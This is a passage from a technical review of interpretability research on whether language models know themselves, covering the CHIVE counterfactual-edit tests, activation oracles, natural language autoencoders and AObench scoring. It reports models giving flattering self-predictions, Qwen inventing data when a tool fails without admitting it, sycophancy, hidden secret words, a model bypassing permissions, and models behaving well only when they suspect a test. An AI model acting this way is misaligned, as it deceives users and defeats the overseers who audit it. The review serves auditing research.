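Asking about AI agents in general worked as well as asking the model about itself. Averaging several predictions removes noise, so the last row, which looks even worse for self-knowledge, doesn't show that any single model has more information about the target than the target itself has. In a fairer comparison, a model's predictions had a correlation of 0.27 with its own behavior and 0.25 with that of other models.

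Similar behavior across models doesn't fully explain the lack of a self-advantage. In the tests of customer-service agents, for instance, much of the variation was specific to each model, which left room for a self-advantage. Frontier models showed no clear improvement in self-knowledge. The one consistent effect of asking models about themselves was that their answers became more flattering. On tests of harmful behavior, models given only a description of the situation predicted rates 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general.

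Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned four models on records of the models' own behavior. This improved some predictions but also changed the behavior being predicted, so the predictions partly described how the models had behaved before fine-tuning.

### Which tasks favor the model itself

The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence for privileged access as mixed. Much of the variation in results depends on what researchers ask about and whether they train the models first.

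| What the model reports | Is it available in a single run? | Training | Advantage for the model itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Property of a short reply | Yes | On self-prediction | 13 to 17 points over another model |
| Property of a long reply | Unlikely | On self-prediction | No success to compare |
| Its probabilities for sentences | Yes | None | None beyond similarity |
| Its sampling temperature | Not directly | None | None |
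| Presence of an injected concept | Yes | None | Clear, but little access to the content |
| Random decision weights | Probably | On choices | Clear over the original model |
| Its rate of some behavior | No | None | About 0.02 in correlation |

The clearest positive results concern something the model can compute while it answers. Blandfort and Pawar make a similar point about their negative result. The activations in a single run can contain a property of the reply they would produce, but not a rate of behavior over many situations. A model could report such a rate only if training had stored it as a fact or if the model could infer it from what it knows about AI systems.

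Having information available doesn't guarantee that a model can report it, though. A model uses its probabilities for sentences whenever it writes, yet its answers about grammar showed no special access to them. Training may explain why some models succeeded, since most of those had learned either to predict themselves or to act on the preferences they reported. The main exception is the tests with injected concepts, which disturb the model much more than an ordinary thought probably would.

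The choice of comparison model matters too. The large self-advantage after training came from comparing models as different as Llama and GPT-4o, while the strict test with near-copies used models without that training. Researchers could combine the two by training a model and a near-copy with different initial weights to predict the first model's short replies. If the first model still did better, resemblance would be a much less likely explanation.

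## Predicting how a changed prompt would change behavior

In the self-prediction tests, a model predicted how it would reply to a new prompt. A related task is to predict whether the model would have behaved the same way in an earlier exchange if the prompt had been slightly different. Researchers find the answer by editing the prompt and running the model again. The original transcript doesn't contain this answer, so a verbalizer that rebuilds the transcript perfectly still doesn't have it, though a good text reader might predict it from general knowledge of how language models behave. As with self-simulation, the answer counts as privileged only on the looser reading, because anyone who can prompt the target can run the edited prompt.

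### How CHIVE builds its questions

Most earlier tests of this kind planted a known cue in the prompt, such as a suggested answer to a multiple-choice question. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) looks for causes that nobody planted. Its pipeline, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), first has the target model answer each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Claude Opus 4.6 reads the replies and flags an unexpected behavior that occurs in at least 30% of them. It also writes a yes-or-no question for detecting the behavior in a single reply, which a separate model uses to measure how often the behavior occurs. An Opus agent then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, collecting 30 new replies for each. A judge scores how well these experiments support the agent's explanation,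 and the pipeline drops the weakly supported cases.

In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min), which computes

⌊*r* · max⌋ + min

where *r* is a random number from 0 up to but not including 1, and the brackets mean rounding down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first term is between 0 and 9, so the result is between 2 and 11. Gemma said that it was between 2 and 9, and it misstated the range in 26 of 30 replies. When the agent renamed the parameters "a" and "b" and changed nothing else, the error occurred in only 1 of 30. The names had misled Gemma, although they have no effect on what the function does.

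CHIVE turns such experiments into claims that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. To keep the labels clear, a claim counts as true only if the edit moved the rate by at least 50 points, and as false only if it moved the rate by at most 15 points. The table applies these thresholds to some of the edits in the randomNum case.

| Prompt | Error rate | Label for a claim about this edit |
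|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | |
| Parameters renamed "a" and "b" | 3% | True |
| Parameters renamed "upper" and "lower" | 57% | None |
| Request to find bugs | 43% | None |
| Comment explaining what each parameter does | 73% | False |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% | False |

The gap between the thresholds is useful because the rates are noisy. With 30 replies before an edit and 30 after it, the standard error of the difference in rates can be as high as √(2 × 0.25 / 30), or 13 percentage points.

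The agent's explanations are less reliable than its measurements. In this case, the agent listed the idea that Gemma was avoiding pointing out a bug as refuted, even though a request to find bugs had halved the error rate. Karvonen and colleagues therefore score predictions only against the measured outcomes. The false claims are also hard to dismiss at a glance, because each is about an idea the agent thought worth checking.

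They then removed claims with vague causes, edits that changed several things at once, and results they couldn't reproduce. This left 1,294 claims about Gemma and 1,497 about Qwen3-8B.

### No benefit from reading activations

In the main test, Claude Opus 4.8 reads a transcript and a claim, then estimates the probability that the claim is true. The baseline predictor gets nothing else. The other predictors can also make up to five calls to a tool that reads the target model's activations. One tool is an activation oracle, which answers questions about a chosen stretch of the transcript. The others are an NLA and a sparse autoencoder with labeled features, both of which can describe up to 32 tokens per call.

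The table shows the AUC on the claims about Gemma, including repeats of the test with two other predictors.

| Predictor's evidence | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With NLA | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool helped any predictor, and two of the tools made Gemini's predictions considerably worse. Karvonen and colleagues repeated the test on Qwen3-8B with Opus as the only predictor and again found no benefit.

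Accuracy didn't improve either. From the transcript alone, Opus judged 73% of the true claims and 74% of the false ones correctly, or about 73% overall. With the NLA's descriptions, it judged 63% of the true claims and 81% of the false ones correctly, or about 72% overall. The descriptions made Opus more likely to say that an edit would have no effect, which raised its accuracy on false claims and lowered it on true ones.

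The researchers tried many ways to make the tools more useful. Changing the number of calls or tokens changed the AUC by −0.012 to +0.004 relative to the baseline. Giving the predictor the NLA's description of every token in short transcripts didn't help, nor did having Claude Fable 5 optimize the prompts and settings overnight.

They also ran the test on Qwen3-8B with its written reasoning switched on. The transcript reader's AUC was 0.87, and the tools still added nothing. But the written reasoning didn't always reveal the cause of Qwen's behavior. When Qwen had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them, it always chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, and gave the show's popularity as the reason. After the agent moved the show to the end, Qwen chose it in only 4 of 30 replies. A tool that revealed the effect of list position would have corrected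 a reader who trusted the reasoning.

### Cause and effect without the link

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tools' descriptions mention both the feature of the prompt and the behavior, but almost never mention that one causes the other. They checked this for the NLA on 479 true claims by having a judge read every description the predictor had requested. The judge found the causal link stated for only 3 of the claims (0.6%), and for 1.2% when it read descriptions of every token in the transcript.

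Weaker clues were more common. The judge found at least one description supporting the proposed link for 47% of true claims and 30% of false ones. These clues alone predicted the labels with an AUC of 0.60, but adding them to the transcript reader's predictions raised its AUC by only 0.001, so the reader had already got most of the same information from the text. In the randomNum case, for example, Karvonen and colleagues report that an NLA description described Gemma as "likely generating a random integer between min and max". This helped the predictor, but Gemma's reply contained the same mistake.

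The missing link explains the activation oracle's failure less convincingly, because a predictor can ask an oracle directly what caused a behavior. The oracle may still answer with a plausible guess, though, as it did when asked about backtracking.

Even a correct description can point to the wrong cause. In one prompt, a user asked what goals streamers on the video site Twitch set, without naming a channel. Gemma looked up the channel "xqc", which appeared in the prompt only as the default setting of an unrelated tool. Changing that default stopped Gemma from looking up xqc, so it had been copying the name from there. But xqc is a famous streamer, and the NLA descriptions mentioned famous streamers. After reading them, the predictor lowered its probability from 0.56 to 0.32 that changing the default would change the behavior. Gemma may well have represented xqc as famous, but that wasn't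 why it looked up the channel.

Some of the tool's successes are also doubtful. Gemma recommended MiniLM, a model that can't generate text, for building a chatbot. The edit added a reminder that the chatbot had to reply in natural language, but Gemma's recommendation didn't change. The predictor had correctly lowered its probability of a change from 0.50 to 0.25 because no description mentioned the difference between models that can and can't generate text. However, the NLA made the predictor more likely to expect no effect in general, so that tendency could also explain this success.

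Karvonen and colleagues also asked whether the NLA had been necessary in four published case studies. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English prompt in Russian. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues noticed that the NLA descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, which led them to training examples that paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. For each case, Karvonen and colleagues described the behavior without its cause and asked two older Claude models for five guesses. The published cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time for every case and model. Karvonen and colleagues knew the causes when they wrote their descriptions, so they may have included hints. The result still suggests that these case studies are weak evidence that the NLA can find causes nobody would guess, although an investigator would have to work out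 which guess is right.

### Training a model to predict its own changes

The claims can also serve as training data. Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on about 37,000 claims about itself and Qwen3.5-397B on about 40,000. Each model is given its own transcript, followed by a claim, and answers yes or no.

Both models improved on new claims, including ones from simulated risky conversations that were unlike the training prompts, and on planted hints, which the training hadn't targeted. In one hint test, the hint was the user's opinion about who was in the wrong in a personal dispute. Before training, Qwen3-8B almost always predicted that removing the hint would change its answer, so it was right half the time. After training, its accuracy was about 87% on these opinions and 65% on hints in multiple-choice questions. Opus 4.8, which had no training on Qwen and was given only the transcripts,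 scored about 78% on the opinions and 83% on the multiple-choice hints.

On new claims, the trained models' AUCs were within 0.03 of Opus's. So the training generalizes, but a good text reader can do about as well without access to the target's internal state.

Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on the same 23,944 claims about Qwen, then did the same with claims about Llama. In both cases, the other model predicted the target model's behavior as well as the target did. This also suggests that the models learned about the target from the training examples, which any capable model can do.

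Such training also changes the behavior being predicted, so Karvonen and colleagues trained another version of Qwen3-8B with a penalty that kept its ordinary behavior almost unchanged. This version's predictions were no better.

Training the models to explain their behavior in free text worked less well. The explanations helped weak models predict the effects of edits, but misled strong ones with specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

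### A self-advantage with planted hints

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025), Li, Guo and colleagues, a different team from the one behind PersonaQA, did find a self-advantage with the same pair of models. They added a hint, such as "Hint: The answer is B", to multiple-choice questions and recorded the target's answers with and without it. They then fine-tuned each model to predict whether removing the hint would change the target's answer, and what the answer would be without it. The table shows how often both predictions were right.

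| Target | Target predicting itself | Other model | Target without training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 83.4% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 63.8% | 56.7% | 8.1% |

As in Binder and colleagues' main test, the advantage appears in both directions, but it is much larger for Qwen (25 points versus 7).

Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why their result differs. They note that Binder and colleagues found no advantage in a hint test with GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, so the effect may be fragile. Alternatively, CHIVE's behaviors may be so varied that both models were still learning the target's general habits, and a self-advantage would appear only with more data.

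The tasks also differ in what the predictor sees and how long the replies are, which could matter more. In Li and colleagues' test, the prompt contains the question and the hint but not the target's answer, which an outside reader would normally see in the transcript. The other model has to guess both this answer and the one the target would give without the hint. The target can work out both by simulating itself, since each answer is a single letter. CHIVE shows the target's reply to every predictor and asks about changes in longer replies, which a model can't simulate in a single step. Binder and colleagues similarly found that self-prediction worked for short replies but not long ones. A simple check would be to repeat the hint test with the target's original answer in the prompt.

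Li and colleagues report a self-advantage on two further tasks, in which the explaining model receives a vector from the target, much like a verbalizer. In the first, the explaining model describes the kind of text that activates a feature found by a sparse autoencoder. On features from Llama 3.1 8B, that model itself scored 76 out of 100 and Qwen3-8B scored 70. But the older Llama 3 8B, whose activations are very similar, scored 77. Any model whose activations resemble the target's therefore has the advantage, which Li and colleagues confirm in their analysis. This helps explain why verbalizers usually work better when they start as copies of the target, but it doesn't show that a model has special access to itself.

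The other task concerns activation patching, in which researchers replace an activation from one text with one from another and observe the effect. For example, they might insert an activation from "Rome is the capital of" while the target model reads "Paris is the capital of". The explaining model predicts whether the output will change, and to what. Qwen got both parts right 64% of the time when predicting its own outputs, and Llama did so 54% of the time when predicting Qwen's. Qwen still scored 60% when Li and colleagues trained it without giving it the activation, so most of its advantage over Llama didn't come from reading the activation.

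### Asking whether a hint changed an answer

Bazzani and Mossing use hints to test NLAs. Qwen3-8B reads 31 multiple-choice questions, each with a black square marking one option. The square marks the correct option in the first 30 questions and a wrong one in the last. If Qwen gets the last question wrong, the mark may have misled it, or it may not have known the answer.

To find out, Bazzani and Mossing have Qwen answer the last question five times with the misleading mark and five times without it. If Qwen picks the marked option but answers correctly without the mark, they label the case as influenced. If it gives the same wrong answer with and without the mark, they label it as not influenced. They drop cases in which fewer than four of the five answers agree. This leaves 438 items of each type, matched for difficulty so that a judge can't succeed just by spotting hard questions. The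 judge reads an NLA description of the activation at the last square, along with 48 other labeled descriptions, and estimates the probability that the mark influenced Qwen.

An earlier task by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looks similar but tests something very different. Its transcripts contain about 30 questions, and the marks are either all correct or all incorrect. The judge has to decide from an NLA description which kind of transcript it is. Anyone who knows the answers to the questions can check this from the text, whereas in Bazzani and Mossing's task even that reader can't be sure whether Qwen would have known the last answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably do well on this and their other tests, which they designed to compare NLAs with each other.

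The hint-influence score rose during the first 100 steps of NLA training and then stopped improving. Changes that helped on most of the other tests, such as giving the NLA activations from several layers, did not improve it either. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may contain little information about what the model would have done with a different prompt, and that the NLA already reports the information they do contain. They cite the CHIVE result in support.

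But the choice of token could also explain the plateau. If the square marks the first option, Qwen computes the activation there before it processes the other options, which include the correct answer. Using an activation from just before Qwen's answer would be a fairer test of whether the information exists. Activations do contain some relevant information, since Ashuach and colleagues found that they help predict whether a model can answer a question correctly.

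### What activations could reveal about another prompt

This kind of question is difficult even for a perfect reader of activations because, as Denamganaï argues, two models with different weights could compute the same activations for a transcript and still react differently to an edited prompt. The activations then don't determine what the target would do, but they can still be evidence, for instance if they show that the target has misread an ambiguous sentence that the edit would clarify.

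Karvonen and colleagues leave open whether the activations lack the relevant information or their tools failed to extract it. If the activations lack it, finding causes would require access to the weights or to the computation that connects the activations. Their training experiment provides some evidence that the activations offer little usable information beyond the text. When Qwen rereads its transcript, it computes nearly the same activations as before, and it had tens of thousands of examples from which to learn how to use them. Llama had the same examples but not Qwen's activations, and it did equally well. However, a model may be unable to use information that a probe could find, so training a probe on the claims would be a more direct test.

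The read-only rule excludes some of the best methods for studying causes. A predictor that could edit the prompt would simply run the experiment that determines the label, and one that could steer or patch activations could approximate that experiment. The results therefore don't measure how well those methods work. The best possible score under the rule is also unknown, because some effects may be impossible to predict without running the edited prompt. A small gain over an AUC of 0.81 might be close to the most any read-only tool could achieve.

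CHIVE's questions also favor text readers, because every cause is something an investigator could edit in the prompt. In a comment on *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*, a forum version of the work, one of the researchers expects activations to be more useful when such experiments are hard to run. For example, a model might avoid causing serious harm only because it suspects a test, and it is hard to make a test of serious harm look real. A reader of the post suggests that many of CHIVE's behaviors may be simple habits from the training data. If lists of shows usually start with the best one, a model may pick the first show without any other processing that a tool could detect.

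The negative result still matters for harder cases. Developers' reports on their models sometimes use these tools to argue, for example, that a model viewed bypassing its permissions as legitimate. Karvonen and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only if the model wouldn't have bypassed them had it viewed doing so as illegitimate, which is again a claim about a changed situation. They recommend treating such claims as suggestive until an experiment confirms them, and separating what the tools revealed from what a reader could have learned from the transcript.

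## Broad task suites and how they are scored

CHIVE contains only questions about causes, so tools that add nothing on CHIVE may still help with other kinds of questions. Any single task has this limitation. In Introspect-Bench, the best model on one task was below average on another. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* reports that narrow classifiers, language models reading the text, and an agent with interpretability tools each did best on different tasks.

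The best settings for a method also depend on the task. Bazzani and Mossing tried averaging the activations of neighboring tokens before giving them to an NLA. Averaging over more tokens made the NLA less likely to reveal a secret word but, up to a point, more likely to reveal that the target had made up data. The secret word appears mainly in descriptions of tokens at the start of the assistant's turn, so averaging dilutes it, while any token in a made-up passage can reveal that the data is made up. A researcher who tuned the method only on secret words would have chosen a poor setting for detecting made-up data.

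Two broader task suites came out in 2026. Bauer and colleagues released AObench for activation oracles in June, and Bazzani and Mossing published a suite for NLAs in November.

### The tasks in AObench

AObench has eleven tasks, several of which come from Jakkli and colleagues or from Karvonen and colleagues. Bauer and colleagues designed it to measure what an ideal oracle should be able to do, and tried to limit the benefit of text inversion. The last column below contains an assessment of how far they succeeded, based on Denamganaï's argument that activations can beat a transcript only when the transcript doesn't settle the answer.

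| Task | What the oracle has to do | Could the text supply the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Secret word | Name the word that a fine-tuned model is hiding | No |
| Activation sensitivity | Give different answers for the same tokens taken from different contexts | Not the tested tokens, but the earlier context could |
| Interrupted answer | Predict the answer to an exam question that the target would give if forced to stop reasoning | Often |
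| Backtracking | Predict whether the target is about to revise its reasoning | Sometimes |
| Sycophancy | Detect that the target is adjusting its answer to please the user | Partly |
| Missing information | Notice a gap in the problem that the target has overlooked | Yes, for a careful reader |
| Persona | Answer questions about the system prompt | Yes, if the reader has the system prompt |
| Numbers | Name the numbers in an arithmetic equation | Yes |
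| Problem domain | Identify the subject of the reasoning | Yes |
| Hallucination | Avoid details that the context doesn't support | Yes |
| Vagueness | Describe the reasoning in concrete, checkable terms | Yes |

Only the secret-word task rules out text inversion completely. In *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) took the activations before the target had replied, so the text contained no clue to the word. In some wrong answers, the oracles copied a word from the prompt, as we would expect from text inversion.

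Bauer and colleagues also consider activation sensitivity a relatively clean test. It resembles Jakkli and colleagues' missing-information test, which kept a stretch of reasoning fixed and changed the problem before it. An oracle that only decodes the tested tokens will give the same answer in every context and fail. But an oracle that also recovers some of the earlier text can pass, and because the task checks only whether the answers differ, they could all be wrong.

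The persona task is harder to classify. Bauer and colleagues call it PersonaQA and say they reused it from Karvonen and colleagues, whose version asked about invented people. Answering that version would require knowledge that only the target has. But Bauer and colleagues describe their task as questions about the system prompt, the instructions placed before a conversation, and a reader of the full text could answer those questions.

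The numbers task also differs from its apparent source. Jakkli and colleagues asked which number the target was about to produce, but AObench's description mentions the numbers in the equation itself, which text inversion would recover. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the workshop version of Jakkli and colleagues' study, oracles were at or near chance on all three of its tasks that text inversion couldn't solve. An oracle with this weakness could still raise its AObench average by inverting text better. Bauer and colleagues also supply at least 20 activations by default, which helps the oracle on complex questions but gives it more text to recover.

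### Adjusting scores for chance

An accuracy of 60% is poor on yes-or-no questions and impressive when there are 20 possible words. To average such tasks, researchers usually put them on a common scale:

adjusted score = (*a* − *b*) / (1 − *b*)

where *a* is the accuracy and *b* is the accuracy expected by chance. A score of 0 then means chance and 1 means perfect. The table shows what happens to an accuracy of 60%.

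| Task | Chance level | Calculation | Adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 0.50 | 0.10 / 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Four options | 0.25 | 0.35 / 0.75 | 0.47 |
| Twenty words | 0.05 | 0.55 / 0.95 | 0.58 |

Researchers define chance in different ways. *MuseBench* (2026), a test of how models understand audiovisual art, uses one divided by the number of options. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) uses the accuracy of the best constant answer. The two definitions agree when every answer is equally common. If "No" is correct in 70% of cases and an oracle is right in 65%, its adjusted score is 0.30 by the first definition and −0.17 by the second. The second score is negative because always answering "No" would have been more accurate. The difference matters for oracles that tend to say "No" whatever the activations. Bauer and colleagues avoid the problem on yes-or-no tasks by recommending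 the AUC, for which chance is always 0.5. Adjusted for chance, the AUC of 0.83 in the dispute over sycophancy would become 0.66.

Bauer and colleagues report chance-adjusted scores without giving the formula, so their formula may differ in detail. It's also unclear what chance means for a score such as vagueness, which a language model assigns to a free-form description.

Chance is a much weaker baseline than a text reader, whatever the formula. If a text reader also got 60% on the 20-word task, the oracle's adjusted score would still be 0.58, even though it gained nothing over the text. Using the text reader's accuracy as *b* would give the share of the text reader's errors that the activations remove.

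### What raised the AObench score

Bauer and colleagues' training method averaged 0.435, compared with 0.244 for Karvonen and colleagues' method with the same amount of training. Bauer and colleagues report that scores improved on most tasks.

Replacing Pan and colleagues' questions with new ones about the target's reasoning accounted for about a third of the rise and alone took the average to 0.310. Predicting nearby tokens in the target's own reasoning instead of in web text took the average from 0.244 to 0.274. Reading layer 22 instead of layer 18 added 0.025, and reading five neighboring layers added about 0.05. Doubling the strength of the inserted activations helped slightly.

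The benefit of using several layers is uncertain, because the abstract of Bauer and colleagues' workshop version reports no substantial improvement from it. Part of the rise in score may also come from training that resembles the test more closely, since the new training questions and several AObench tasks are about chains of thought. Although the score nearly doubled, Bauer and colleagues call the gains in capability marginal and the gains in usability substantial.

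None of these steps shows that the oracle reveals more than the input. The closest test was an early trial, reported only in a footnote, in which a copy of the model trained on text instead of activations did about as well as the oracle. Bauer and colleagues ran it only once and don't treat it as strong evidence.

The trial would be much more useful if it reported a score for each task, since an average over all eleven could hide the differences between them. A copy of the original Qwen3-8B that reads only text should fail on secret words, because only the fine-tuned models' weights contain the word. It should match or beat the oracle on problem domains and numbers.

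### The suite for natural language autoencoders

Bazzani and Mossing's suite uses Qwen3-8B as the target model, with an NLA that normally reads layer 24. Besides the hint-influence test, the suite covers six kinds of information.

The first tests what the target has inferred about an author. The NLA describes activations from blog posts, book excerpts and English essays, and Claude Opus 4.8 judges which group each description implies. The groups are three age ranges for bloggers, three periods between 1700 and 1920 for books, and nine native languages for essay writers. Bazzani and Mossing removed documents that state or directly imply the answer. They chose these attributes because knowing them helps a model predict the next word, although its training as an assistant probably didn't teach it to report them.

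The fabrication test uses 62 office tasks, such as looking up a license record, that Qwen can't complete because a tool is broken. It keeps only the cases in which Qwen reliably invented the missing value and didn't admit it. The judge checks whether the NLA describes the value as invented, for example as "mock license records". On honest transcripts, the judge wrongly finds such a description about 1% of the time. A reader with only the text could also see that the tool failed and that a value then appeared without a source. The test therefore can't distinguish an NLA that reads Qwen's awareness of the invention from one that reconstructs these events and infers that the value was invented.

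The secret-word test uses 20 fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B. The NLA describes the activation at the start of the assistant's turn, and the judge gets three guesses at the word. As in AObench, text inversion can't help. The steering test also controls for the text. Bazzani and Mossing add a vector for one of 58 concepts to the activations at layer 12 while Qwen processes an unrelated web page, then check whether the NLA's description shifts toward the concept. The page stays the same, so if descriptions shift toward the concept more often than usual, they must reflect the added vector.

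An NLA can pass the mathematics test by recognizing the type of problem. Claim accuracy is the share of checkable claims about the text that are true, so perfect text inversion would score 1. So the suite, like AObench, combines tasks that need the target model's weights with others that need only its input.

### Descriptions that help a weak reader

Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B about each attribute of a document's author in 32 wordings, giving it either the whole document or a set of NLA descriptions of the document's activations. Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost every wording, which reverses the usual result.

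This counts as a gain over the input-only baseline when Qwen reads the text, but the gain disappears when Claude Opus 4.8 reads it instead, because Opus was much more accurate from the text alone. The evidence about an author's native language or century was therefore in the writing, and Qwen had failed to use it when asked. The descriptions revealed more than Qwen could report from the input, but we can't conclude that they revealed more than the input itself.

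Even for Qwen, the source of the advantage is uncertain. Bazzani and Mossing interpret it as latent knowledge, meaning that Qwen represents the attribute but doesn't report it. But before the NLA learned to reconstruct activations, it learned to imitate descriptions written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, which had read the text. Sonnet had to name the two or three features most useful for predicting the next word, and an author's style or period could easily be among them. The NLA may have learned from Sonnet's descriptions to infer such attributes and state them. A good control would train another copy of Qwen to write Sonnet's descriptions from the text instead of from activations. If that copy's descriptions helped Qwen just as much, the advantage would come from the training and not from access to activations.

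The result could still be useful in an audit. Opus can serve as a stronger reader for a model as small as Qwen3-8B, but an auditor of the most capable model available has no stronger reader. A description that states what the model has inferred could then save the auditor work that no other reader can do. Testing this would require attributes that a frontier model infers but can't reliably report. Bazzani and Mossing note that their three attributes don't meet this requirement for Opus 4.8.

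### Scores that diverge during training

Bazzani and Mossing tracked the scores over 500 steps of reinforcement learning, averaging over four versions of the method with three runs each. Every score improved sharply in the first 100 steps. After that, the scores for secret words and steering kept improving for most of training, while those for author age and hint influence leveled off. The scores for historical period and mathematics declined, even though the NLAs were still getting better at reconstructing activations.

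They give three possible explanations:

1. The activations may not contain the information. Even Opus is much worse at judging a blogger's age from the text than at judging a book's period or a writer's language, so Qwen's activations may contain little about age.
2. The activations may contain the information, but describing it may do little to improve the reconstruction. Other details then replace it as training continues. This could explain the declines in historical period and mathematics.
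3. Describing the information may improve the reconstruction, but the NLA may not have learned to do so yet. This fits secret words and steering, and suggests that better training would help.

NLAs are trained to reconstruct activations, and another of their experiments shows that much of a good reconstruction score can come from quoting the input. They gave an NLA the activations of 12 consecutive tokens and had it reconstruct the last activation. The longest run of text copied into its descriptions averaged 11.2 tokens, compared with 2.8 for the ordinary NLA. They then trained a reconstructor on the last 12 tokens of the text instead of a description, and it explained 64% of the variance in activations, compared with about 80% for the NLA.

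A score can also fall because of how the descriptions are written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the writing quality of their NLAs' descriptions fell steadily during training. A judge may then miss information that is still present, and the score would fall as if the NLA had stopped reporting it.

### Question wording and planted answers

A verbalizer's score also depends on the wording of the question. Li and colleagues tested this on feature extraction with four rewordings of each question. Average accuracy fell by 0.044 for LIT and 0.014 for Patchscopes, but one small change to the question of which country a dish comes from reduced performance by as much as 60%. Because the activations were the same each time, such a drop reflects how the verbalizer responds to the question, not a change in what the target represents.

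Li and colleagues also planted wrong answers in the question, and LIT's accuracy fell further. When they gave LIT activations from the snippet about the New Zealand coin and tentatively suggested that the currency was the forint, LIT replied that it was the New Zealand dollar. When they wrote that the currency must be the shekel, LIT agreed. Verbalizers were more likely to reject a false suggestion about a familiar country such as the United States than about a less familiar one such as Ukraine, which suggests that they were relying partly on their own knowledge. Patchscopes' accuracy fell less, but it was lower to begin with.

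This is a serious problem for auditing, where auditors often build their suspicions into their questions. If an auditor asks why the target is deceiving the user, the verbalizer may give a reason even when the target is not deceiving anyone. Researchers can test for this by asking the same leading question about activations from a harmless conversation.

NLAs receive no question, so a user can't mislead them this way. But a judge still has to grade their descriptions, and the judge's instructions can affect the score too.

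### Judges, vagueness and invented details

Bauer and colleagues warn that language models are noisy judges of open-ended answers. They tried to train oracles on a judge's preferences, but the judge couldn't reliably distinguish good answers from bad ones, even with an explicit list of criteria. The training was unstable, and in a further attempt, some scores rose and others fell.

Judges do better on narrow questions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model decide whether an NLA description showed that the target suspected it was being tested. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the model on 97%. How good this figure is depends on the share of descriptions that showed suspicion. If 90% had shown none, a judge that always answered "no suspicion" would have agreed with the researchers on 90%, and 97% agreement would give an adjusted score of 0.70.

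A judge can also supply part of the answer. If an NLA's description mentions tides and the night sky, a judge with three guesses may well name "moon", although the description only narrowed down the secret. Bazzani and Mossing reduce this problem for the questions about authors by telling the judge to count only definite claims in the description.

Measures of accuracy can also reward saying less. Claim accuracy is

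correct claims / (correct claims + incorrect claims)

A description with six correct claims and four incorrect ones scores 0.60. If the NLA keeps only two of the correct claims, it scores 1, but its reader learns less. Something like this happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalized false claims throughout training. One source text was about a Korean language event with Cornell gift cards as prizes. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed it at Berkeley and Loyola Chicago, while the penalized one mentioned only a "likely university setting". The judge was instructed to give almost no credit to vague statements, but also to prefer a short description without errors to a rich one with some, which may explain the result.

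Bazzani and Mossing got a better balance by adding the penalty only in the last 50 steps. Claim accuracy rose substantially, while the vagueness score rose only from 3.2 to 3.6. The main drawback was that the NLA reported steered concepts less often. The penalty may cause this directly, because the judge compares claims with the text, and a steered concept isn't in the text. Rewarding an NLA for agreeing with the input could therefore discourage it from reporting anything the input doesn't contain.

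The AObench oracles showed a similar tension. When Bauer and colleagues introduced their new questions, hallucination at first got worse, which they attribute to the oracle making more specific claims that a judge could find false. They report that the hallucination score then improved steadily from 68.8% to 84.6% (higher means fewer hallucinations). Over the whole set of changes, the score for specific answers rose from 0.076 to 0.205, a clear improvement but still low on a scale where 1 is perfect. The hallucination score combines four tasks, including problem domain and numbers, so much of its improvement could come from better text inversion.

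### Asking the same question several times

Variation among a verbalizer's randomly sampled answers can help identify guesses. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for the secret word ten times and kept an answer only if at least eight samples agreed. This filter raised accuracy from 46.6% to 94.3% but kept only 19.4% of the cases. Correct answers therefore fell from 46.6% to about 18% of all cases, a loss of more than half.

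Variation counts against an answer here, whereas it raised the score under the any-layer scoring that inflated the results for Patchscopes.

Torrielli and colleagues measured the confidence of four oracles by how often 20 sampled answers to each question agreed. The most frequent answer was more likely to be right when more samples agreed on it, with an AUC between 0.72 and 0.89. The oracles' own confidence ratings, from 0 to 100, were useless. The oracle for Gemma 2 9B gave 100 almost every time, and the one for Qwen3.6-27B gave higher ratings on average when it was wrong.

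They also found that an oracle's free answers understate what it can extract. They measured the probability it gave to each of the 20 possible words and took the word with the highest, instead of letting it write an answer.

| Oracle | Free answer | Best of 20 listed words |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 41% | 65% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 23% | 53% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 22% | 59% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 43% | 55% |

In most wrong free answers, the oracle named none of the 20 words and instead wrote something generic, such as "secret" or "password". These generic words took probability away from the right one. Chance accuracy is at most 5% in both columns, so easier guessing can't explain the difference. But an auditor looking for an unknown secret has no list of candidate words, so the free-answer scores are more realistic for that purpose.

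Agreement shows that an answer is stable, but not where it came from. A verbalizer that recovers "New Zealand" and supplies "dollar" from its own knowledge might do so all 20 times. Agreement is good evidence on secret words because neither the text nor the oracle's own knowledge makes the right answer more likely. Even then, the result depends on the oracle's training, since Bersia and Gaintseva's oracle for the "leaf" copy was confident in its wrong answers.

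### Comparison of task types

The table compares the main kinds of task by what a verbalizer or model needs to answer correctly. Researchers have not yet run some of the controls.

| Task | A correct answer depends on | Useful controls | What researchers found |
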